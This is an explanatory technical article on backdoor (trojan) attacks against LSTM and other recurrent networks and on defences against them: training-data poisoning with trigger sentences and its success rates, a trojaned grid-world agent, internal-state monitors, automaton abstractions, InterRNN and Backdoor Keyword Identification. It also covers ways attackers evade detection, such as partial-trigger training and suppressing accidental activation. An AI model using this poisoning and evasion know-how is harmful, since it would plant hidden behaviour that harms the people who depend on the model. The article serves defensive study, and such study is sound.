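# Detecting and preventing trojan attacks on LSTM and other recurrent networks

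## How a backdoor enters a recurrent network, and what a defender can inspect

A trojan attack, also called a backdoor attack, trains a hidden response into a neural network. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the attacker's trigger, which can be a word, a sound, an observation or a visual pattern, it gives the output the attacker chose. A model with a backdoor is called a trojaned model, and in classification tasks the chosen output is called the target class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. By 2019 researchers had applied the attack to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as film reviews, spoken commands or the observations of a software agent. Most experiments on defending these networks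 date from the next few years.

### What a recurrent network computes

An ordinary feedforward network passes an input of fixed size through its layers once. A recurrent network takes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the simplest version as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

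where $x_t$ is the current input (for text, a vector that stands for a word), $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, $U$ and $W$ are matrices of learned weights, and $g$ is a nonlinear function. The weights stay the same at every step and only the state changes. To classify a review, the network runs through all its words, and the hidden state after the last word serves as a compressed representation of the text. A small feedforward network then turns that vector into a probability for each class.

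Simple recurrent networks are poor at using information from far back in the sequence, partly because the error signal in training tends to shrink to nothing on its way back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. It adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and a set of gates that control what enters and leaves it. In the form that Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, use, the equations are:

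$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and biases. Each gate is therefore a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new information is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state, which is all that later layers receive.

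The forget gate matters most for backdoors. If it stays at 0.99 for some element of the cell state and nothing new comes in, about 37% of the original value is left after 100 steps. At 0.9, practically nothing is left. A well-trained LSTM can hold information for several hundred steps, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The information also spreads between cells. Every gate receives the full hidden state of the previous step, according to *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), so one disturbed cell can influence all the others a step later.

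One common variant, the bidirectional LSTM, runs one network forward through the text and another backward, and joins their states. Another, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), also uses gates but has no separate cell state, so a defence that inspects $c_t$ must be adapted to work on it.

### Poisoning the training data

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) gives an example with two sentiment models, one clean and one trojaned. A review praises a film's acting, photography and story line, and both models correctly label it positive. When someone adds the neutral sentence "I watched this 3D movie", the clean model still labels the review positive, but the trojaned model labels it negative.

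The attacker gets this result through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to data that someone else will train on. The attacker picks a trigger sentence and a target class, takes some reviews from another class, inserts the trigger at a random position in each, changes their labels to the target class and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the target label because the poisoned examples all contain it. Because the positions are random, the model responds to the trigger anywhere in a text, so the attacker can later put it wherever it reads naturally.

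Dai and Chen had measured how well this works a year earlier, in 2019, but in the opposite direction, making a model label negative reviews as positive. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on 10,000 IMDB film reviews plus between 50 and 500 poisoned ones, and tried trigger sentences of three lengths. They tested each length on 300 triggered reviews and averaged the results for each setting over five runs. The table gives the share of triggered reviews that the model labelled positive.

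| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.52% | 72.59% | 78.44% |
| 100 (1%) | 81.96% | 90.29% | 95.47% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.76% | 98.15% | 98.32% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.60% | 99.73% | 99.40% |

The clean model classified 84.50% of ordinary reviews correctly, and the trojaned models classified between 83.49% and 84.43% correctly. A user who tests only for accuracy would see a drop of about one percentage point at most, which is easy to attribute to chance.

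NIST describes a trade-off between the success of an attack and how hard the poisoned examples are to find, since methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a larger share of it. In Dai and Chen's results, reducing the number of poisoned reviews from 200 to 50 lowers the success rate of the five-word trigger by 39 percentage points, but that of the 15-word trigger by only 20. Clean-label attacks, in which the attacker cannot change any labels, usually need more poisoned examples.

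### Supplying the data or supplying the model

In Dai and Chen's threat model, the attacker does not know the network's architecture and can only supply training data, not alter the training process. These limits fit an organisation that trains on crowdsourced data, public data, or data pooled from several parties.

An attacker who supplies the whole model has much more freedom. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual route, in which an organisation without the computing power to train a large network hires an outside service, which can plant a backdoor during training or alter the parameters afterwards. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), which presents an open-source tool for producing trojaned models, adds the case of a user who downloads a published model and adapts it to a new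 task. The backdoor can survive the adaptation. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls the rewards throughout training to teach a single LSTM agent two complete strategies, one for the user and one for the attacker. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without showing each other their data, and a malicious participant controls only part of the training.

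Someone who sells a trojaned model has no reason to hand over the poisoned examples, and without them the defender has no training set to clean.

### What the defender holds, and what counts as early

Chen and Dai sort defences by what the defender has access to. This division is useful because it also determines what "early" detection can mean, a term that papers use for quite different moments.

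A defender who holds the suspect training set is in the best position, because the trigger is somewhere in the data. The defender can compare examples, remove the suspicious ones and train again. Chen and Dai's own method, Backdoor Keyword Identification, takes this approach and requires no trusted clean data. For this defender, early detection means finding the poison before training the model that will go into use, though this may first require training a model on the contaminated data. Chen and Dai's method uses that first model's internal states to find the poisoned examples, and the defender then trains a replacement.

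Other defenders have only a finished model. They can examine its parameters and run any input through it, often with the help of a small set of trusted clean examples, but they don't know whether it has a trigger or what the trigger would look like. They can search for an input fragment that behaves like a trigger (trigger reconstruction) or check how closely the model resembles known trojaned models. For these defenders, early detection means detection before deployment, which Yang and colleagues call the ideal and leave as an open problem. If the model fails the inspection, the defender can reject it or try to repair it, for instance by pruning (deleting some of its units) or retraining.

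In the third position, the defender runs a deployed model. This defender sees the real inputs, including the trigger when an attack comes, but has to detect the attack while the model is running. With a classifier, that means detecting it before anyone acts on the label. With an agent that takes a long series of actions, it means detecting it between the appearance of the trigger and the first harmful action. That interval may be long, since Yang and colleagues note that an attacker can make the behaviour change well after the trigger, though the delay also makes the cause harder to identify. An operator who can neither retrain nor replace the model may have no option but a run-time filter, even though, as Chen and Dai object, such filters leave the backdoor in the model.

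### Measuring attacks and defences

Chen and Dai define the measures for attacks and for data cleaning. The two error rates for detectors that check live inputs come from Gao and colleagues.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples ÷ clean examples in the original training set |
| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs |
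| Precision | Poisoned examples among those removed ÷ all examples removed |
| Recall | Poisoned examples among those removed ÷ all poisoned examples |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | Clean inputs that the detector flags ÷ all clean inputs |
| False acceptance rate (FAR) | Triggered inputs that the detector lets through ÷ all triggered inputs |

Suppose a training set contains 100 poisoned reviews and a cleaning method removes 120 reviews, 90 of them poisoned. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Low precision means losing clean reviews, which usually matters little in a large dataset. Low recall is more serious because a backdoor needs few examples. A method with 50% recall would leave 50 poisoned reviews in Dai and Chen's training set, and with that many their five-word trigger still worked more than half the time. The attack success rate after retraining is therefore worth measuring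 alongside recall.

A high attack success rate can also mislead if the model has become bad at recognising the class under attack. Karra and colleagues therefore test a trojaned model on three sets of data: clean examples of every class, triggered examples, and clean examples of only the classes the attacker altered. Good results on all three indicate a working backdoor in an otherwise sound model.

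A stricter threshold lowers FAR but raises FRR, because it catches more triggered inputs and also flags more clean ones. An earlier paper on run-time detection, *STRIP* (2019), describes the usual compromise of accepting a slightly higher FRR to lower FAR, the rate that matters for security. Even a small FRR can be a burden. If a system receives 10,000 clean inputs and 10 triggered ones in a day, a detector with an FRR of 3% and a FAR of 0% raises 310 alarms, of which 300 are false. *STRIP* also says that triggered inputs are likely to be very rare in practice, so this imbalance is probably normal. A scanner of finished models makes the same two kinds of error, but about whole models.

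These figures also depend on the attack the researchers chose to test. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it, may do much better.

### Why defences for images do not carry over directly

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had validated existing defences only on image tasks. NIST found in 2025 that most backdoor attacks still target computer vision. Several defences designed for images rely on assumptions that do not hold for sequences.

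Trigger reconstruction assumes that the defender can adjust the input smoothly. An image is a grid of numbers, so the defender can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would move the model towards a given class. Neural Cleanse, the first method for trigger reconstruction, uses this to optimise a pattern until it reliably sends images to one class. Words do not allow tiny changes, as there is nothing halfway between "film" and "movie". A gradient does exist for the word vectors the network works with, so Chen and Dai slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that one cannot calculate an input gradient for text. But following that gradient normally leads to a point that corresponds to no word. Trying every combination is not feasible either, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3.2 × 10²¹ sequences of five. NIST adds that trigger reconstruction assumes a trigger in a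 fixed location, whereas Dai and Chen's trigger sentence can appear anywhere in the review.

Image defences also tend to compare the activity of one layer across many inputs and look for units that respond to the trigger. *Text backdoor detection using an interpretable RNN abstract model* (Fan and Si, 2021) argues that a recurrent layer does not keep the same feature space across inputs, so a defender cannot simply match a trigger to particular units. The network uses the same weights at every time step, and a unit's value at the fortieth word depends on the thirty-nine words before it. Deleting a unit to repair the network also changes the computation at every step, whether or not the input contains a trigger.

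Variation in text length also complicates inspection. Image classifiers usually work on pictures of a fixed size, but the four text collections in Chen and Dai's experiments average between 46 and 272 words per document, and the network produces a hidden state for each word. To compare documents, a defender has to reduce these states to one vector. The last hidden state is the obvious choice, but Jurafsky and Martin note that it reflects the end of a text more than its beginning. Averaging weights all the states equally, so in a 272-word document the five states at the words of a five-word trigger make up less than 2% of the average.

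The largest difference is that in a recurrent network the effect can outlast its trigger. A backdoored image classifier misclassifies an image that contains the patch, then classifies the next one correctly. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that an LSTM's memory cell can hold a value unchanged while its gates are closed, without affecting the output. Yang and colleagues' agent, which navigates a simple grid-world, encountered its trigger for a single time step and then headed for the attacker's destination. A detector that checks each observation separately can catch such a trigger only at that step, because afterward the evidence is in the hidden and cell states.

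## Monitoring hidden and cell states while the model runs

A trojaned LSTM agent can keep following the attacker's strategy long after the trigger has gone, so its internal state is the obvious place to look for evidence of the attack. In 2019, Yang and colleagues at GE Research recorded how the units of a trojaned agent responded to its trigger. They found a pattern that a clean agent lacked and proposed two defences based on it.

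### An agent with two destinations

The agent starts at the bottom of a square grid. The user wants it to reach a square at the top right, while the attacker wants it to reach one at the top left. Holes lie at random positions in between. The agent sees only the 3×3 block of squares around it, so it needs some memory of what it has seen and done. An LSTM with 64 units in its first layer and 32 in its second provides that memory and chooses the moves.

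Training switched the agent between two environments. In the normal environment, it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the user's destination and −1 for falling into a hole or ending up in the wrong place. In the trojan environment, a coloured patch, the trigger, appeared in its field of view for a single step at a random moment, and from then on only the attacker's destination earned the reward. The training program measured the agent's performance in both environments and more often chose the one where it did worse. To do well in both, the network also has to store whether the patch has appeared.

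Yang and colleagues trained this agent and a clean one on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. On these grids, with no trigger, they report success rates of 94.8% and 93.4%. They attribute both figures to the trojaned agent, but the first is presumably the clean agent's. They then tested both agents on grids of other sizes, with 1,000 trials for each setting. In the table, success means reaching the user's destination when there is no trigger and the attacker's destination when there is a trigger.

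| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19×19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23×23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On small, crowded grids the backdoor is unreliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cell states may not have settled by the time the trigger appears. On large grids the trigger works almost every time, but the agent gets worse at its legitimate task, failing in a fifth of trials without a trigger at 27×27. It probably often heads for the attacker's square without the trigger rather than navigating badly, since it crosses grids of the same kind safely in 99.6% of trials once it has seen the trigger. A user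 who tested this agent on grids larger than its training grids might therefore notice something wrong without a special detector.

### Impulse and step responses

To find out what the trigger did inside the network, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times in both environments, on 27×27 grids with 90 to 100 holes. The trigger always appeared at step 12. The holes changed position from run to run, so a difference between the average curves after step 12 reflects the trigger and not one particular layout. The units' hidden and cell states behaved in one of three ways:

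- **Impulse response:** the value reacts strongly when the trigger appears and soon returns to its normal range.
- **No response:** the value does not react significantly.
- **Step response:** the value leaves its normal range and stays outside it for a long time.

Both agents showed impulse responses, which is unsurprising because a coloured patch is an unusual observation for a clean network too. Only the trojaned agent showed step responses.

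This is only a correlation, so the researchers manually changed the values of some step-response units while the agent was moving. The agent still avoided the holes, but it switched from the user's destination to the attacker's, or vice versa. These units therefore control the agent's goal separately from its ability to reach it. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in other trojaned agents and conjectured that an LSTM tends to store such long-term information in very few cells. They don't report how many cells were involved or how often the manual changes worked, and they tested all their agents in the same simple grid-world.

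### How a cell can hold the change

The forget gate multiplies the previous cell state at each step, so a gate that stays close to 1 can sustain a step response to the trigger on its own. At 0.99, 61% of the change the trigger made to the cell state remains after 50 steps, which is easily enough to influence the agent's choices. At 0.9, only about 0.5% remains.

A leaky cell can still hold a value if the network keeps topping it up. If the forget gate stays at $f$ and every step adds an amount $u$, the cell settles at

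$$c^* = \frac{u}{1-f}$$

so with $f = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$ it stays at 1 indefinitely. The additions have to continue after the trigger disappears, and the recurrent connections make this possible. The cell's value passes through the output gate into the hidden state, which helps to determine what the network writes into the cell at the next step. A high value can in this way produce the additions that keep it high. A defender who inspected only the forget gates would miss such a cell, so the values themselves need watching.

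The stored value is also fragile. If the forget gate drops to 0.05 for one step, a value of 1 becomes 0.05. The cell can also store a large value when no trigger is present if the input gate opens wide for a step. Yang and colleagues suspect that such events explain the strangest entry in the table, the 0% on the empty 23×23 grid.

That grid had no holes to vary, so all 1,000 trials on it were identical, and the trojaned agent went to the attacker's destination although no trigger had appeared. In the recordings, the step-response cells left their normal range between steps 23 and 30. In another run, however, the trigger had activated the backdoor, but at about step 20 the value of a representative cell suddenly fell and the agent abandoned the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues call a sequence of ordinary observations that has this effect an unintentional trigger. Most of the ones they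 found occurred in environments quite unlike the training environments.

### The proposed monitor

Yang and colleagues' first proposal, based on the step responses, is a program that monitors the LSTM's internal states while the agent runs. If the states move towards abnormal ranges, the program would either alert the user or automatically reset the states. Yang and colleagues did not build the monitor, so they have no false rejection or false acceptance rates for it, and they did not test automatic resetting.

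To build such a monitor, the defender would first have to define the normal range of each value. They could run the agent many times in situations believed to be free of triggers and record the mean and spread of every value. The ranges would have to account for time, because the state early in a journey may differ from the state once the network has settled. If the trojan activates unintentionally in some of these runs and the agent ends at the attacker's destination, the ranges will include values that the monitor should flag. The defender would have to discard runs in which the agent went to the wrong place, which is simple in a grid-world but harder in tasks where the right outcome is less clear.

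Choosing the threshold is also difficult. The agent has 96 units, each with a hidden and a cell value, which makes 192 numbers at every step. If the clean values followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and a monitor with that threshold would raise a false flag roughly every second step. It would also react to impulse responses, which clean agents have as well. A better rule would raise an alarm only when a value stays outside its range for, say, ten steps in a row. An agent crossing a large grid can tolerate that delay, but it may be too long for the autonomous vehicle that Yang and colleagues use to illustrate the danger, whose behaviour changes after one frame of sensor input.

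The delay matters less if the attacker has designed the agent to wait for a critical decision before changing its behaviour. During that incubation period the agent's actions look normal, but the network must already be storing the fact that the trigger appeared. A monitor of internal states could in principle raise the alarm before any harmful action. However, the attacker can shorten the time this evidence is present. Yang and colleagues describe a variant in which another trigger switches the agent back to normal.

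The manual changes give some support for resetting, because they redirected the agent without damaging its navigation. However, the researchers knew which units to change because they had compared runs with and without the trigger. A defender doesn't know the trigger and would have to pick the units from their abnormal values alone. Setting the whole state to zero would avoid that choice but would also erase what the agent has learned about its surroundings so far. Resetting only the cell state might not be enough, since the old hidden state still feeds into every gate at the next step and could restore the abnormal value.

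Yang and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. They saw no step responses in clean agents, but they expect that some layouts would produce them, for example when an agent is stuck and has to store a temporary goal for many steps while it makes a long U-turn. They conclude that a step response is not sufficient evidence of a backdoor. In a more varied task, where clean agents often change plans, lasting changes in the state would presumably be common. The monitor would then either raise many false alarms or need a way to tell a legitimate change of plan from one caused by the attacker.

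In the empty grid, by contrast, a monitor would raise an alarm although no trigger had appeared. This would be a false rejection by the usual definition, but the alarm would be correct for the user's purposes because the agent was in fact heading for the attacker's destination. An attacker has good reason to prevent these accidental activations. Yang and colleagues suggest training on more varied environments, adding peephole connections (which give the gates direct access to the cell state), or heavily penalising the agent whenever the hidden strategy starts without a trigger. They warn that the penalty may also make the agent miss some real triggers, which an attacker may be willing to accept.

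Yang and colleagues also suggest examining the distribution of the LSTM's parameters, but they offer no measurements for this idea either. Trojaned agents seem to use more cells to store information than clean ones, and this might show up in the weights. A defender could run such a test before deployment, without waiting for a trigger. Researchers later took a related approach, training classifiers on whole models, and others built defences specifically for agents.

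### Describing the network as an automaton

A monitor that checks each cell's value against an expected range suits an agent whose state settles between events. It suits a text classifier less well, because every word changes the state and a large value may only mean that a review contains a strong adjective. An alternative is to track how the whole state vector changes from word to word. To do this, researchers approximate the network with a finite automaton, a model with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

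Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, give a procedure for LSTMs and GRUs:

1. Run every training text through the network and save the hidden state after each word.
2. Group the saved vectors with k-means, an algorithm that chooses $K$ centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each group, or cluster, stands for many similar hidden states.
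3. Replace each text by the sequence of clusters it passes through, followed by its label.
4. Arrange these sequences in a tree that counts how often each beginning occurs. If 80 sequences begin with cluster *a* and 50 of them continue with *a* again, the probability of that step is 50/80, or 0.625.
5. Merge branches that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for everything that can follow. What remains is a probabilistic automaton.
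6. Check how often the automaton and the network give the same label, a measure called fidelity. If it is too low, add a cluster and repeat.

One example is a film review that, without its stop words, reads "film rival live fine little amuse-bouche keep appetite whetted". With two clusters, the network is in cluster 1 for the first three words, moves to cluster 0 at "fine" and stays there. From that position, the automaton gives an 84.6% probability of a positive label and a 15.4% probability of a negative one. The automaton needs the network's hidden states to do this, so it runs alongside the network rather than replacing it.

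Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on networks with 512 hidden units. The extracted models had an average fidelity of 89% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 96% on short IMDB reviews. An earlier method, which kept only the most frequent transition out of each state, achieved 64% and 62%. The probabilities raise fidelity this much because one cluster contains many different vectors, and the same word can move them to different clusters.

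With an automaton built from normal texts, a defender can calculate the probability of a new text's route by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. A trigger sentence in the middle of a favourable review should cause an abrupt and unusual move, but whether that move stands out depends on the number of clusters. If there are only two, one for favourable and one for unfavourable passages, and 5% of steps from the favourable cluster lead to the unfavourable one, the trigger's effect looks like that of a "but" in a mixed review. With more clusters, the trigger may lead to a cluster that normal reviews hardly ever reach.

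The stopping rule in the last step does not ensure this. Fidelity measures agreement on ordinary texts, so an automaton can agree with the network on 96% of them and contain no trace of the backdoor. Dong and colleagues used their automata to detect adversarial texts, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary network. They did not test the automata on trojaned networks.

### InterRNN

Fan and Si applied automata to backdoors in 2021 with a method called InterRNN. It uses a nondeterministic finite automaton, in which the same word can lead from one state to several others, to identify the words responsible for a decision. It then looks for trigger words by comparing the network's behaviour on backdoor sentences and normal ones.

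Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, describe the scoring in a little more detail. InterRNN assigns each word an importance, based on its position and the abstract model, and two further scores called existence influence and deletion influence. It also inserts the suspect word into a set of clean sentences and measures the average change in the predicted probability. Then it does the same with similar words. In symbols, with $S$ for the clean sentences, $p$ for the predicted probability and $s + w$ for sentence $s$ with word $w$ inserted, the average change is

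$$\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \left[ p(s + w) - p(s) \right]$$

If $\Delta(w)$ exceeds the average for similar words by more than a threshold, InterRNN treats $w$ as a trigger. Suppose inserting "3D" into positive reviews raises the probability of a negative label by 60 percentage points on average, while comparable words raise it by 5. The 55-point difference would be hard to explain by the word's meaning. The comparison is needed because some words, such as "dreadful", legitimately change the prediction wherever they appear. Words similar to "dreadful" would have much the same effect, so the difference would be small.

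Sheng and colleagues list LSTMs and GRUs as the networks tested and whole sentences as the triggers. Fan and Si report in their abstract that the method detects backdoors effectively on four benchmark datasets and explains decisions better than earlier techniques, but they give no error rates there.

The insertion test addresses part of the objection that Yang and colleagues raised against their own monitor. An unusual internal state is only a reason for suspicion, and InterRNN's test checks whether the suspect word controls the output. But for a 20-word sentence, with 100 clean sentences and five similar words for each suspect, the test would require 12,000 extra runs of the network, unless the importance scores first narrow the list of suspects. That may be acceptable for reviewing stored messages but not for a system that has to respond immediately.

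Testing one word at a time also assumes that a single word of the trigger has a noticeable effect by itself. This is plausible when the attacker inserts a fixed sentence, because training doesn't force the network to respond only to the whole sentence. However, Sheng and colleagues describe an attack that prevents single words from having this effect by adding training examples that contain only parts of the trigger, with their correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to the whole trigger. Its developers tested it on BERT, a Transformer, but it changes only the training data and could be tried on an LSTM.

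A related method, *RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021), traces a suspicious state to its cause in the training set. It models the network's behaviour over all its training data, groups the network's states into clusters, and calculates which training examples most influenced how the network handles a given piece of input in a given state. *RNNRepair* demonstrates several uses, including locating a backdoor and correcting influential mislabelled examples. The method works only if the defender has the training data.

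### Whether clusters correspond to meaningful states

All these methods assume that hidden states in the same cluster mean roughly the same thing. This is partly justified, because if two texts put an LSTM in exactly the same hidden and cell state, the network will produce the same outputs for any text that follows. Clustering extends this reasoning from identical states to nearby ones, where it may not hold.

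In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption by training recurrent networks to recognise 59 artificial languages, each defined by an automaton with at most a dozen or so states. They ran the automaton and the network on the same sequences, so they knew which automaton state each hidden vector corresponded to. For LSTMs, they joined the hidden and cell states into one vector. This is also sensible when checking for backdoors, because a closed output gate can keep a value stored in the cell state out of the hidden state.

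They measured the quality of a cluster by its ambiguity, which is the entropy of the true states within it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$A = -\frac{1}{\ln N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

$N$ is the number of true states, and $p_i$ is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state $i$. Ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all $N$ states. The researchers scored a whole clustering by averaging the ambiguity of its clusters, giving larger clusters more weight.

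Of the networks they trained, 1,350 reached at least 80% accuracy. With eight times as many clusters as true states, k-means sorted the vectors perfectly in 58% of these networks. The average ambiguity was only 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67, which for a language with 12 states is about as uncertain as an even split between five of them. Another algorithm, mean shift, was almost always perfect in one setting, but only because it hardly grouped anything, producing up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors. Muškardin and colleagues concluded that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clustering alone and recommended combining it with techniques such as the probabilistic automata that Dong and colleagues use.

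The information is usually present even where k-means fails to find it. A simple linear classifier given the true states as labels separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks, but a defender looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have these labels.

Ambiguity is probably higher in real text classifiers than in these networks. Muškardin and colleagues found that it falls as a network's accuracy improves during training, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for the LSTM they examined. Their networks learned languages with exact rules, and most had to classify all the validation data correctly before training stopped. Dong and colleagues' classifiers correctly classified only 77% to 84% of test reviews. It is also unknown what the true states of a film review would be.

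A low average ambiguity also does little to show that the clustering has separated rare states, and the state a backdoor adds is rare by design. Suppose a cluster contains 98 vectors from normal texts and 2 from triggered ones, and treat these as two of 12 true states. The cluster's ambiguity is about 0.04, which is very low, even though the clustering has failed to separate the backdoor state from the normal one.

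If Yang and colleagues are right that a few cells store the attacker's goal, k-means is likely to group vectors from before and after the trigger together, because it compares vectors by their overall distance across all units. Suppose the trigger shifts 3 of the agent's 96 hidden values by 0.8 each, while the other 93 typically differ by 0.3 between ordinary situations. The trigger adds 1.9 to the squared distance, and the ordinary differences add 8.4, so the clusters will reflect where the agent is in the grid. A monitor that checks each cell separately would clearly detect the three shifted values, if the false alarms from the other 93 are tolerable.

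## Finding trigger words in a poisoned training set

A defender who holds the training set may have hundreds of copies of the trigger, because the attacker put the same words into every poisoned text, whereas a monitor on a running network has to detect the trigger from its effect on a single input. Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), which Chen and Dai published in 2020, uses both the trigger's effect and its repetition. It measures how strongly each word changes the LSTM's hidden state, then looks for a word that repeatedly causes large changes in texts with the same label.

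BKI takes these measurements on a model trained on the suspect data, then cleans the data so that a second model can be trained on it. The defender doesn't need to guess the trigger or the target class.

### Scoring each word

Chen and Dai took the idea from an attack on text classifiers that finds the most important words in a text in order to alter them. BKI gives every word two scores. The first is the change in the hidden state when the network reads the word:

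$$f_1(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert_\infty$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ means the largest absolute change in any single unit. If a word changes one unit from −0.1 to 0.6 and every other unit by less, $f_1$ is 0.7. This measure suits backdoors if Yang and colleagues are right that an LSTM stores long-term information in very few cells. A distance summed over all 128 units of Chen and Dai's network could hide one large change among many small ones, a problem k-means has.

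A large jump may fade before the end of the text, however, and the classifier uses only the final state. For the second score, BKI therefore deletes the word, runs the shortened text through the network and compares the two final hidden states:

$$f_2(w_i) = \lVert h_l - h'_{l,i} \rVert_\infty$$

Here $h_l$ is the final state for the full text and $h'_{l,i}$ is the final state without word $i$. The importance of word $i$ is $f = f_1 + f_2$. Hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so $f$ is always below 4.

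The two scores partly compensate for each other. A word early in a long review may change the state sharply, but its effect may fade by the end, which gives a high $f_1$ and a low $f_2$. If two words of a trigger can each activate the backdoor alone, deleting one changes little at the end, but the first still causes a visible jump in the state when the network reads it.

BKI keeps the $p$ highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. Chen and Dai set $p$ to 5 based on the scores in texts poisoned with the trigger "time flies like an arrow". Only "flies" and "arrow" scored high, and which of them scored higher varied from text to text. The other three words scored about as low as ordinary ones. Keeping one keyword per text would have split the evidence between "flies" and "arrow", whereas keeping five usually includes both. A much larger $p$ would include more ordinary words and cause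 BKI to remove more clean texts.

### Ranking the keywords

A high score alone does not identify a trigger, since words such as "dreadful" probably score high too. BKI therefore builds a dictionary of the keywords from all the texts. Each entry covers one keyword $k$ in texts with one label $c$, and records how many texts produced it ($num$) and its average score ($\overline{f(k)}$). All the poisoned texts carry the target label, so separating entries by label prevents other texts from diluting the average for "flies" if it is also a keyword in a few ordinary texts from other classes.

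BKI then ranks the entries with the formula

$$g_{(k,c)} = \overline{f(k)} \cdot \log_{10} num \cdot \log_{10} \frac{(\alpha n)^2}{num}$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts and $\alpha$ is a setting, 0.1 in the experiments. The average score is the main factor. The first logarithm pushes down rare words, some of which have even higher averages than the trigger words, and is zero for a keyword that occurs once. The second pushes down very common ones. Together, the two logarithms are largest when a keyword occurs in $\alpha n$ texts.

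Take a training set of 25,000 texts, so that $\alpha n$ is 2,500, and three invented keywords:

| Keyword | Texts | Average score | First logarithm | Second logarithm | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 500 | 1.2 | 2.70 | 4.10 | 13.3 |
| Common word | 2,500 | 0.6 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 6.9 |
| Rare outlier | 2 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 6.49 | 3.1 |

The trigger word scores highest by a wide margin, although the common word has the ideal frequency and the outlier has the highest average. The frequency terms do little except exclude rare words. Their product peaks at 11.5 for 2,500 texts and is 11.1 at both 500 and 12,500, the latter being every text of one class in a balanced two-class dataset. To come close to the trigger word, another word would have to be a keyword in practically the whole class and still score as high as a trigger.

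BKI treats the entry with the highest $g$ as the trigger word and removes every text that has this word among its five keywords, regardless of the text's label. A text that contains the word stays in the training set if five other words in it scored higher.

### Results on four datasets

Chen and Dai tested BKI on a bidirectional LSTM with 128 hidden nodes and four text datasets: IMDB film reviews (2 classes), DBpedia encyclopedia entries (14), posts from 20 newsgroups (20) and Reuters news reports (5). They attacked each with six trigger sentences, including "no cross, no crown" and "it includes the following aspects", which gave 24 trojaned models. They chose poisoning rates high enough for every attack to succeed at least 90% of the time. The ranges in the table cover the six triggers.

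| Dataset | Training texts | Poisoning rate | Recall | Precision | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 2% | 98.0–100% | 90.4–99.6% | 98.0–99.8% | 9.7–14.7% |
| DBpedia | 14,000 | 2% | 97.5–100% | 98.9–100% | 97.4–100% | 0–2.1% |
| 20 newsgroups | 15,056 | 3% | 91.8–99.8% | 99.6–100% | 92.6–96.5% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Reuters | 6,523 | 4% | 95.0–100% | 99.2–100% | 97.5–99.9% | 0.3–11.7% |

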